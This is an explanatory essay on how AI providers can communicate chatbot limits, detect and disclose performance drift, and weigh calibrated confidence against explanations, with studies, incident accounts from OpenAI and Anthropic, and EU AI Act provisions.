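Even a complete card is written for specialists. An engineer can look up a test, see what kind of question it contains and compare the score with another model's. The patient sees a standing warning in the chat window, such as the line "AI can make mistakes" that products like ChatGPT and Gemini show below the conversation. This warning is true whether a system is wrong once in a million answers or every other time. Because it accompanies every answer, it can't help her tell a wrong answer from a right one. At best it could make her a little more careful with all of them, as randomly placed hedges did in the experiment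 with Copilot.

### Why limits are hard to write down

A company would struggle to replace this line with something more useful, because language models do well on some tasks and badly on others that look much the same. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, and answers from Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went as high as 7. A user who knew only that these systems could write essays and computer programs would not have guessed that they miscount letters. Counting letters is awkward for them because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

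Knowledge of facts is uneven for a different reason. Kalai and colleagues show that, for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, a model fresh from its initial training on text should have an error rate of roughly this size or more:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \gtrsim \text{share of training facts that appear exactly once}$$

The idea, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many of the facts in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. A birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Further training can teach it to abstain instead, so this doesn't prove that chatbots must hallucinate. But it suggests that whether a model knows a fact or invents one depends partly on how often the fact appeared in its training text, which users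 can't see.

How often a fact appears in training text doesn't fully explain whether a model gets it right. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, as the theory predicts for facts that appear often. But invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, even though books and articles also tend to appear many times in online text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be a poor way to store such records. A developer who wrote a statement of limits from the theory alone would have left out invented references.

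Chatbots also seem uneven on medicines, handling patients' questions about cancer drugs better than questions about drug interactions. Calling them either reliable or unreliable on medicines would be misleading.

A more precise statement of a chatbot's limits would need more testing than anyone can do. A thousand medicines make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million combinations of three, even before counting doses, kidney disease or the different ways patients phrase questions. The publisher of an interaction database faces the same number of combinations, but it can list the pairs the database covers, and a pharmacist who looks up any other pair finds no entry. A chatbot will usually answer whether or not it has been tested on that pair. Its company can still truthfully describe the uses it has tested and say that it hasn't tested the rest.

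### Five ways to warn people about health answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a fuller account of the risks has more effect than the standing warning. According to a poll they cite, 32% of American adults had used a general chatbot for health information in the past year. They recruited 500 adults online and randomly assigned them to five conditions. In the baseline condition, 116 people saw only the line "AI can make mistakes". The other 384 first read a series of cards. The cards covered either general risks of language models or risks specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models produce errors, for example by generating text from probabilities.

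Each card had an example of a bad answer and a description of what was wrong with it. Readers had to wait five seconds before moving on, and then rated how important the risk was. Everyone then looked at the same five chatbot conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, and answered questions about trust.

Trust was lower among people who had read the cards (2.73 on a five-point scale) than in the baseline condition (3.13). Cards about health lowered it more than general ones did. Explaining how the errors arise seemed to lower it slightly further, but this could be due to chance. The cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, although Zhou and colleagues had expected them to. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, a difference that could also be due to chance.

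The study didn't measure decisions, so it can't show whether the cards improved them. Participants answered a single question about how confident they felt, and someone who has just learned that chatbots invent facts may have good reason to feel less sure. The fall in trust isn't necessarily an improvement either. No professional had checked the answers in the five conversations, so nobody knows whether 2.73 or 3.13 is closer to the trust they deserved. Since every condition involved some form of warning, the study also can't show whether "AI can make mistakes" has any effect by itself.

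The results by task are more encouraging. Compared with the baseline group, people who had read the cards leaned more towards a search engine for medical questions and help living with a condition. Their preferences for companionship and lifestyle advice hardly changed. They seem to have applied the warnings where they thought a mistake would matter, rather than turning against chatbots in general.

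After reading the cards, people who did better on a two-question test of AI knowledge felt more confident about when to use a chatbot. Those who did worse lost more trust but gained no confidence, and people who don't enjoy thinking hard about problems became less confident. These patterns come from 15 exploratory comparisons, so some may be due to chance. If they hold up, a single warning will not suit everyone.

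The cards described what can go wrong but apparently not what to do about it. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that warnings that rely on fear work better when they include advice on how to respond. For a patient with several prescriptions, that might mean adding "ask a pharmacist to check the full list" to a statement of the chatbot's limits. The experiment didn't include a message like this.

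## Detecting performance drift and telling users about it

When a company states its chatbot's limits, it is describing the system it tested. If the system later gets worse, the statement becomes false. Performance can drift because users' questions change, the right answers change, or the provider changes the model, its instructions or the software that runs it.

Epic, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because it was raising false alarms after the Covid-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients.

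The right answer to a medical question can change as medical knowledge changes. If regulators warn in June that a drug interacts with verapamil, a chatbot that still answers "no interaction" in July is wrong, even though experts would have accepted that answer in May.

In January 2026, Together AI, a company that runs open models for paying customers, redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

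A system can also perform worse from the start than its users were told. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan from before the pandemic. It found an AUROC of 0.63 for telling patients with sepsis from those without it, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The two AUROC figures came from different hospitals and probably from different definitions of sepsis, so they don't show that the model declined over time. But a doctor in Michigan who relied on Epic's figure was still misinformed, and only a local check could reveal that.

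### Comparing the questions

The quickest check looks only at the inputs. Analysts sort them into groups and compare each group's share in an earlier period, *p<sub>i</sub>*, with its share now, *q<sub>i</sub>*. The population stability index, which banks have long used to monitor credit scores, adds up the differences:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Suppose a hospital sorts its chatbot's questions by how many medicines the patient takes.

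| Medicines | Share before | Share now | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| Three to five | 30% | 35% | 90% |
| Six or more | 10% | 25% | 80% |

The index is 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.14, or about 0.23. By a common rule of thumb, values below 0.1 mean little change and values above 0.25 mean a large one, so this is a moderate shift. If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls from 92% to 89.5%. The hospital can calculate this estimate right away, without marking any new answers.

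The rule of thumb is unreliable for small samples. With ten groups and 100 questions per period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. The index also can't detect a change in the model or in the right answers, since neither affects the questions. A large shift may be harmless if the chatbot handles all the groups equally well.

### How many answers to check

To measure accuracy directly, someone has to mark answers from two periods and compare them. Random variation makes small drops hard to detect. If accuracy was *p*<sub>1</sub> and is now *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of marked answers needed from each period is roughly

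$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. For a fall from 90% to 87%, the formula gives

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0900 + 0.1131)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

in round numbers. A fall to 80% would need only about 200 answers per period, but a fall to 88.5% would need about 6,700.

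Asking the same questions in both periods requires fewer questions, because only answers that change between right and wrong affect the comparison. If 4% of the answers go from right to wrong and 1% go the other way, accuracy again falls by three points, but about 430 questions are enough to detect the drop. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early project of this kind, which asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks every month and some of them every day.

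Over time, a fixed set of questions stops resembling what users ask, its answer key goes out of date, and its questions can end up in a model's training data. It also costs money to run. DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day, shut down after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

A hospital that marks answers every week can plot its results on a control chart, a tool from factory quality control. The chart has a lower limit, usually three standard deviations below normal accuracy *p*:

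$$\text{limit} = p - 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 marked answers a week and a normal accuracy of 90%, the limit is 83.6%. If accuracy really falls to 87%, a given week's result has only about a 9% chance of dropping below the limit, so the hospital would wait about 12 weeks on average for an alarm. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, is quicker for small, lasting drops because it adds up the shortfalls. For weekly accuracy *a<sub>t</sub>*, the running total is

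$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + 0.885 - a_t\bigr)$$

where 0.885 is halfway between normal accuracy and the level the hospital wants to detect. At 90% accuracy the total tends to stay near zero, while at 87% it grows by an average of 1.5 points a week. With an alarm level that gives false alarms about as rarely as the first chart, it would detect the drop in roughly six weeks.

### Answers that nobody marks

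All of these checks except the comparison of inputs need labels, which record whether each answer was right. For a chatbot's advice on medicines, labels are slow or missing, because patients rarely learn that an answer was wrong and have no reason to tell the chatbot's maker if they do. Paying experts to label answers is also slow, since a pharmacist who spent five minutes on each of 1,800 answers would need 150 hours every period.

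Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome used to check it. If a doctor responds to a sepsis alert by giving antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital's records will show a false alarm. Patients who trigger no alert get fewer tests, so the hospital may not discover some cases the model missed.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

Without labels, an outsider can still test whether a service runs the same model as before, or the model it advertises. Software usually reaches a model through an API, an interface that takes prompts and returns answers. An endpoint is the address for one model at one provider. Many companies offer endpoints for the same open-weight model, and some save money by quantizing it, which means storing its weights less precisely.

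Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from an endpoint and from a reference copy of the model. If both run the same model, an answer from one set should resemble answers from the other set about as much as it resembles those from its own. Their test measures resemblance as the number of positions at which two answers have the same token, *k*, and calculates

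$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

where *y* and *y′* come from the reference copy and *z* and *z′* from the endpoint. The result is close to zero if the models are the same. To judge whether it is too large to be chance, software can shuffle the two sets together many times and recalculate it.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as quantization. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Some endpoints' answers differed more from those produced by Meta's weights than a different model's answers would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would be expensive.

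To monitor endpoints continuously, Chauvin and colleagues sent them the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests. Checking an endpoint hourly for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices. In more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They mention contacting four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details, though one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

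Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reveal token probabilities. The 2026 method works without them, using prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing. The team sampled each of five such prompts three times a day. Three samples from an unbroken tie all match a quarter of the time by chance, so they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they detected changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public log of changes confirms one of these, the Mistral redirect.

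A dishonest provider is harder to catch because it could use a cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers also differ in their settings and hidden instructions. It adapted Gao and colleagues' test and the one in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to tolerate such differences. Given 200 requests, neither adapted test could detect a provider that swapped the model on one request in ten. The company's own method counts answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. It detected swaps at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental setups, and flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. It failed completely in one setup, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

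The company got those results on mixtures of answers it put together itself, and its method requires a copy of the advertised model's weights. For closed models, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) discusses secure hardware that could prove which model ran, if providers agreed to use it.

A positive result from any of these tests means the outputs have changed, which could be an improvement. An auditor still needs marked answers to find out whether the service got worse.

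### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4, which was then one of the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52% | 10% |
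| The same code without surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions needing several searches, through a software agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this reading confuses capability (what a model can do) with behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model gets most of its capabilities from its long initial training. Developers often fine-tune it afterwards, which can easily change its behaviour.

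The code results support them. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, so the code wouldn't run as delivered, but with the marks removed, more of it was correct than in March. A similar problem explains part of the rise in the last row. In March, GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the agent's software couldn't read.

The study's test of identifying primes originally included only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", with neither really checking for divisors. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their own test and still found that accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with a factor below 30, while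 Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, more than half of which are even and so easy to identify. The March version could apparently identify easy composites, while the June version mostly didn't check for them. The June version's average answer was about four characters long, down from 638 in March, although the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

So the study is strong evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed, but weak evidence that it lost capabilities. Users may not care about the distinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can do as much damage as a loss of capability, because it breaks prompts and software built around the old behaviour.

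Average accuracy also hides much of the change. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers had changed by June. It no longer made some of its old mistakes but made new ones, so a doctor who had learned which questions it got wrong would have had to learn them again.

Users had little official information about changes to GPT-4. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, the software developer Simon Willison doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, but thought that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here".

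### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives an unusually detailed provider's account of drift. The faults were in the software and servers that ran the models, whose weights had not changed.

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
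- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. This affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for Google's AI chips. The software sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic confirmed the problem in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

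During the first fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some had many more, because a conversation that started on the wrong server tended to stay there.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late August. It began deploying a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

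The sample-size formula suggests why the fault would be hard to detect with tests. Suppose accuracy was normally 90% but 60% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests were affected, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.24 percentage points, and detecting that would take about 250,000 marked answers from each period. If 16% were affected, accuracy would fall by 4.8 points, and about 740 answers from each period would be enough. Ordinary benchmark runs might miss the fault if they didn't go through the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems its customers use.

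Users learned the details in stages. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, announced that bugs had worsened "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4's answers and some of Haiku 3.5's. It gave the dates and said that Anthropic never intentionally lowers quality because of demand. On 12 September, the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. It did not give the 16% figure until its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Willison (2025) notes that Anthropic had already reported a separate fault, which affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

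### Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces them to three changes in the product. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to shorten waiting times, then reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude forgetful by repeatedly deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.

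In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. When engineers later ran a wider set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. One bad result among many evaluations could be a fluke, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop.

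Users' trust remained damaged after the faults ended. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others said the company's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit".

### What a notice could contain

To be useful, a notice would have to cover what changed, which tasks the change affects, how much worse the answers are, and what users should recheck. The table compares Anthropic's notices with that list.

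| | Status page, 9 September 2025 | Full account, 17 September 2025 | Account of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Two bugs, with dates and models | Three faults, with causes, dates and models | Three product changes, with dates and models |
| Which tasks | Not stated | Symptoms only, such as stray Thai words | Mainly coding, especially in resumed sessions |
| How much worse | "A small percentage" of requests affected | Up to 16% of requests affected, but not how much worse the answers were | A 3% drop on one evaluation, for one change |
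| What to recheck | Not stated | One technical setting, in rare cases | Not stated |

The notices explain the causes well, which helps engineers and perhaps restores some trust. They are much less helpful to someone who used Claude's answers in August 2025 and wants to know which ones to doubt. Anthropic was able to estimate how many people had messages sent to the wrong servers, so it may also have been able to tell those people individually.

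For the verapamil patient, a better notice might read: "On 3 June we replaced the model that answers your questions. In our tests, the new model missed 14% of dangerous combinations in lists of six or more medicines, compared with 8% for the old one. If you have asked about a list that long since then, please have a pharmacist check it." She could act on that without knowing anything about models. If the chatbot also shows confidence scores, the company would have to check that they are still calibrated.

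The figures in such a notice take time to collect. A company could announce a planned change on the day it happens and publish the measured effect later. When it suspects a fault, it has to choose between an early warning that may be false and a reliable one that arrives after people have acted on bad answers.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs. Together AI's change log comes close to doing this for model replacements. Researchers and developers would benefit from a complete record, since even a small change can spoil an experiment or break a program. Patients would probably learn to ignore such a record, and they need to hear only about changes that make some kinds of answers noticeably less reliable.

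Businesses that build on a model can partly protect themselves by choosing a fixed version and rerunning their own tests before moving to a new one. This wouldn't have prevented the August 2025 faults, which affected the servers rather than the version of the model.

Anthropic's account of 2026 contains some evidence about whether users act on notices. The company explained the lower reasoning setting in a message inside Claude Code. When users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, it added notices at startup and made the control for changing the setting back more visible. Most people kept the new default. They may have preferred faster answers or dismissed the messages without reading them, but the account doesn't show which. Anthropic then restored the old default, which changed the setting whether or not users read the notices.

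A company could find out more by sending a notice to a random half of the affected users and comparing how many in each half go back and check their earlier answers.

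## Whether uncertainty information can replace reasons

Some researchers think a company could stop explaining its system's outputs to users if it published well-calibrated confidence figures, stated what it had tested, and warned users when performance changed. Whether they are right depends on what people would have used the explanations for.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Patients take both drugs because of their results. Researchers test new drugs in staged trials and keep monitoring them after release, so patients have good grounds to trust them even if they know no pharmacology. *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (Rozario and Čevora, 2023)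 proposes that people judge AI systems the same way.

Medicine also has examples of plausible explanations that did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They were more likely to develop the disease and to die than people who took neither, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

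If tests are better evidence than explanations, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because its staff can understand it may be harming patients. Suppose 10,000 scans include 100 cancers. A readable model finds 85 of them and an opaque one finds 92, with equal numbers of false alarms. The readable model misses seven more cancers, so its readability has to bring a benefit that outweighs those missed diagnoses.

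Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or less bias when a clinician is making a decision about one patient. They recommend thorough validation instead, including tests at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. The Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model was a test of this kind, and the researchers discovered how badly the model performed without having to explain it. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi still sees explanations as useful for auditing and monitoring systems for flaws and biases.

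Rozario and Čevora also think that explanations often fail to answer users' questions. A heat map of a chest X-ray can show which part of the lung led a model to predict pneumonia, but not what the model found there. On some of their projects, users preferred a much less accurate simplified explanation to the model itself because the explanation agreed with what they already believed. These are anecdotes from a consultancy, without numbers. Besides validation, Rozario and Čevora want developers to share code and training data so that outsiders can repeat the tests. Few makers of commercial chatbots share these.

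Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of nearly 50 researchers that includes Ghassemi, take the argument further in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*. They want experts in each field to verify and certify AI systems' performance instead of asking for explanations after the fact, though they would keep interpretability as a technical science. Part of their case is true by definition, because they define a post-hoc explanation as a second model that differs from the one it explains. This implies that the explanation is incomplete but, as with the complexity gap theorem, not that it is badly wrong.

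### Where the comparison breaks down

A drug has a fixed formula and a label that lists the conditions it treats. A model that reads retinal scans can have a similar label, with its measured accuracy for that task and a warning against other uses. A general-purpose chatbot can't, because people ask it about many different subjects and its maker may replace the model next month.

Even for a narrow task, a good test result can mislead. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than competing models, but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have sent home some of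 the patients who most needed treatment.

Defenders of validation reply that the network accurately predicted deaths under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for something else. That is fair, but somebody has to notice the difference between the two uses. Ordinary accuracy tests on the hospital's records wouldn't have revealed the problem, and neither would a confidence figure, since "2% risk of death" could have been perfectly calibrated. A doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have become suspicious. A trial of the network in admissions would probably have exposed the problem too, but only after some patients had been harmed.

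Other researchers defend imperfect explanations more generally. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand a system, make better decisions with it and justify those decisions. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, also reply to critics who doubt that explanation methods are reliable enough for medical guidelines and standards. The claim about better decisions needs support from trials with clinicians, since explanations in the experiments with chatbot answers also made people accept more wrong answers. In a 2025 review of both sides, Blackman finds the case against unexplained systems compelling when they act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole.

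### What 92% confidence settles about a loan

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because its model predicts, with 92% confidence, that she won't repay it. Assume that the figure is perfectly calibrated, so that 92 of every 100 applicants who receive it would fail to repay. The bank would earn €1,000 if she repaid the loan and lose €6,000 if she didn't. Its expected result from lending to her is

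$$0.08 \times 1{,}000 - 0.92 \times 6{,}000 = -5{,}440 \text{ euros}$$

so the bank has all it needs to make its decision. The applicant has other questions.

| Question | Does the 92% settle it? |
|---|---|
| How often are predictions like this right? | Yes, 92 times in 100 |
| Should the bank expect to lose money on the loan? | Yes, given its profit and loss figures |
| Should a person review the case? | Yes, if the bank reviews every case below a set level, such as 95% |
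| Is she one of the eight in 100 who would have repaid? | No |
| Did the bank have the right income and debts? | No |
| Which facts counted against her? | No |
| What could she change before she applies again? | No |
| Did her nationality count against her? | No |
| If the model is wrong about people like her, what is the cause? | No |

The model estimates the chance of default for a person with her record, and the record may be wrong. If a clerk typed a monthly income of €1,200 instead of €2,100, the 92% applies to people who earn €1,200. Calibration checks are unlikely to reveal the error, because a few mistyped records will be among the eight in 100 that the model is expected to get wrong. If the bank tells her that low income was a main reason, she can send in her payslips.

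A calibrated risk estimate can also be based entirely on a factor the bank is forbidden to use, such as nationality. Suppose 20% of loan applicants of one nationality would default, and 10% of applicants of another. A model that looks only at nationality, and gives everyone in the first group a 20% risk and everyone in the second a 10% risk, would be perfectly calibrated because its predictions match each group's default rate.

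An ordinary explanation may not expose this either. Rozario and Čevora warn of "fairwashing", in which a developer picks an explanation method that happens not to show the bias. A better test is to change the nationality on the application and run the model again. If the predicted risk changes, nationality affected the result. This test will not detect the problem if the model never sees nationality but uses postcodes that closely track it. An auditor then has to compare results between groups and find out which inputs stand in for nationality.

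Developers also need to know why a model fails, because a test can show that it fails for part-time workers without showing what to repair. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most of the organisations used them internally, mainly so that engineers could check whether a model made sense and find misleading patterns. Those engineers could also test their repairs, which an applicant can't do.

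Brookings uses the case of exam grades in England to argue that explanation alone doesn't create trust. A simple algorithm gave weight to schools' past results and so favoured rich schools, and students protested once they learned how it worked. But they could object to the rule because they knew what it was, and they couldn't have learned it from an accuracy figure.

### Vredenburgh's right to explanation

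The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to reasons in *The Right to Explanation*. She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules that govern them, planning their lives around those rules, and challenging mistakes. The interest is especially strong when an institution has power over people who can't realistically avoid it. A bank can be such an institution even though nobody has to apply for a loan, because many people need credit to buy a home.

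For this interest to support a right, explanations must protect it better than the alternatives do, and the burden of providing them must be one that nobody could reasonably reject. Vredenburgh considers the objection that evidence of unfair treatment would be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer that rejected him had used a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. With the same score as evidence, they would probably have done nothing, because they wouldn't have known what the test was supposed to measure or why employers thought it mattered.

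The same reasoning applies to the 92%. The applicant could know her score and the model's accuracy and still not know what to challenge.

Vredenburgh defends a right to two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate, which helps people contest a decision. A causal explanation helps people plan by describing what generally leads to the desired outcome, such as the habits that make people more likely to repay loans. Neither has to trace how the model produced a particular score.

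One objection is that simple explanations might be too vague to use and personal ones too expensive to produce. She replies that a general description of the rules is often enough, and cites an Australian government system used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread a person's yearly income evenly across every fortnight. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and claims benefits in the second half, when they earn nothing. The system would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight and send them a demand for money they don't owe. Anyone with seasonal work can see the mistake once they know the rule.

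The example works well because the rule was that simple. For neural networks, Vredenburgh relies on methods that build a simpler model with readable rules, and she considers these methods cheap enough. But she also writes that false explanations are useless or harmful, and the evidence on such approximations is mixed at best. If the bank says that applicants need low debts but its network gives more weight to something else, the woman could spend two years paying off her debts and get the same answer. A bank that takes this right seriously may have to choose a model whose rules it can state truthfully.

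Other philosophers reject the conclusion. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Another difficulty is that nobody can list the criteria for some decisions in advance, such as hiring for a new kind of job. An employer who must state fixed rules beforehand may choose worse candidates than one who can respond to unexpected strengths. This is less of a problem for loans, where repayment is a clear goal and lenders have long used fixed criteria.

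On Vredenburgh's argument, the verapamil patient has a weaker claim to reasons than the loan applicant, because the chatbot has no authority over her and she can ignore it and call a pharmacist. She mainly needs to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. If a health service used the same system to refuse her Paxlovid, her position would be much closer to the applicant's.

### What European law requires

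Regulators already expect different information in different fields. Guidance from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, cites strict standards for justifying lending decisions and extensive performance testing in medicine. The ICO prefers interpretable models for data about people's social circumstances or behaviour, and accepts that methods for explaining opaque models provide only a "close approximation".

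The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of information, but for different people. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing a person's credit, and certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

- Article 13 requires providers to give deployers, the organisations that use a system, enough information to interpret its outputs and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy and known limitations. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its outputs, where it has one. The article therefore asks mainly for performance information and for some help with reasons.
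- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and providers must state the accuracy and how they measured it. This is purely about performance.
- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release. This is also about performance, and it is the duty most likely to bring drift to light.
- Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. It asks for reasons, and it covers most Annex III uses but not products that are high-risk only under Annex I.

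None of the four requires a calibrated confidence figure for each output. The performance information also goes mainly to deployers and authorities, so a refused applicant may get reasons under Article 86 without learning how often the model is wrong.

In July 2026, the European Union amended the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended *Article 113*, Articles 13 and 15 apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Credit assessment is among the uses with the 2027 date, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, says lawmakers wanted more time because the technical standards and certifying bodies weren't ready.

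Articles 72 and 86 are not on the list of delayed provisions, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but they may have little effect yet. The amended law exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, this would let a bank keep using today's credit model after December 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

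The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where Articles 13 and 15 may apply less fully to products, including medical devices, because other safety laws protect people at least as well.

Data-protection law in Europe already gives a refused applicant a right to reasons for automated decisions, so she doesn't have to wait for these rules. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into the result.

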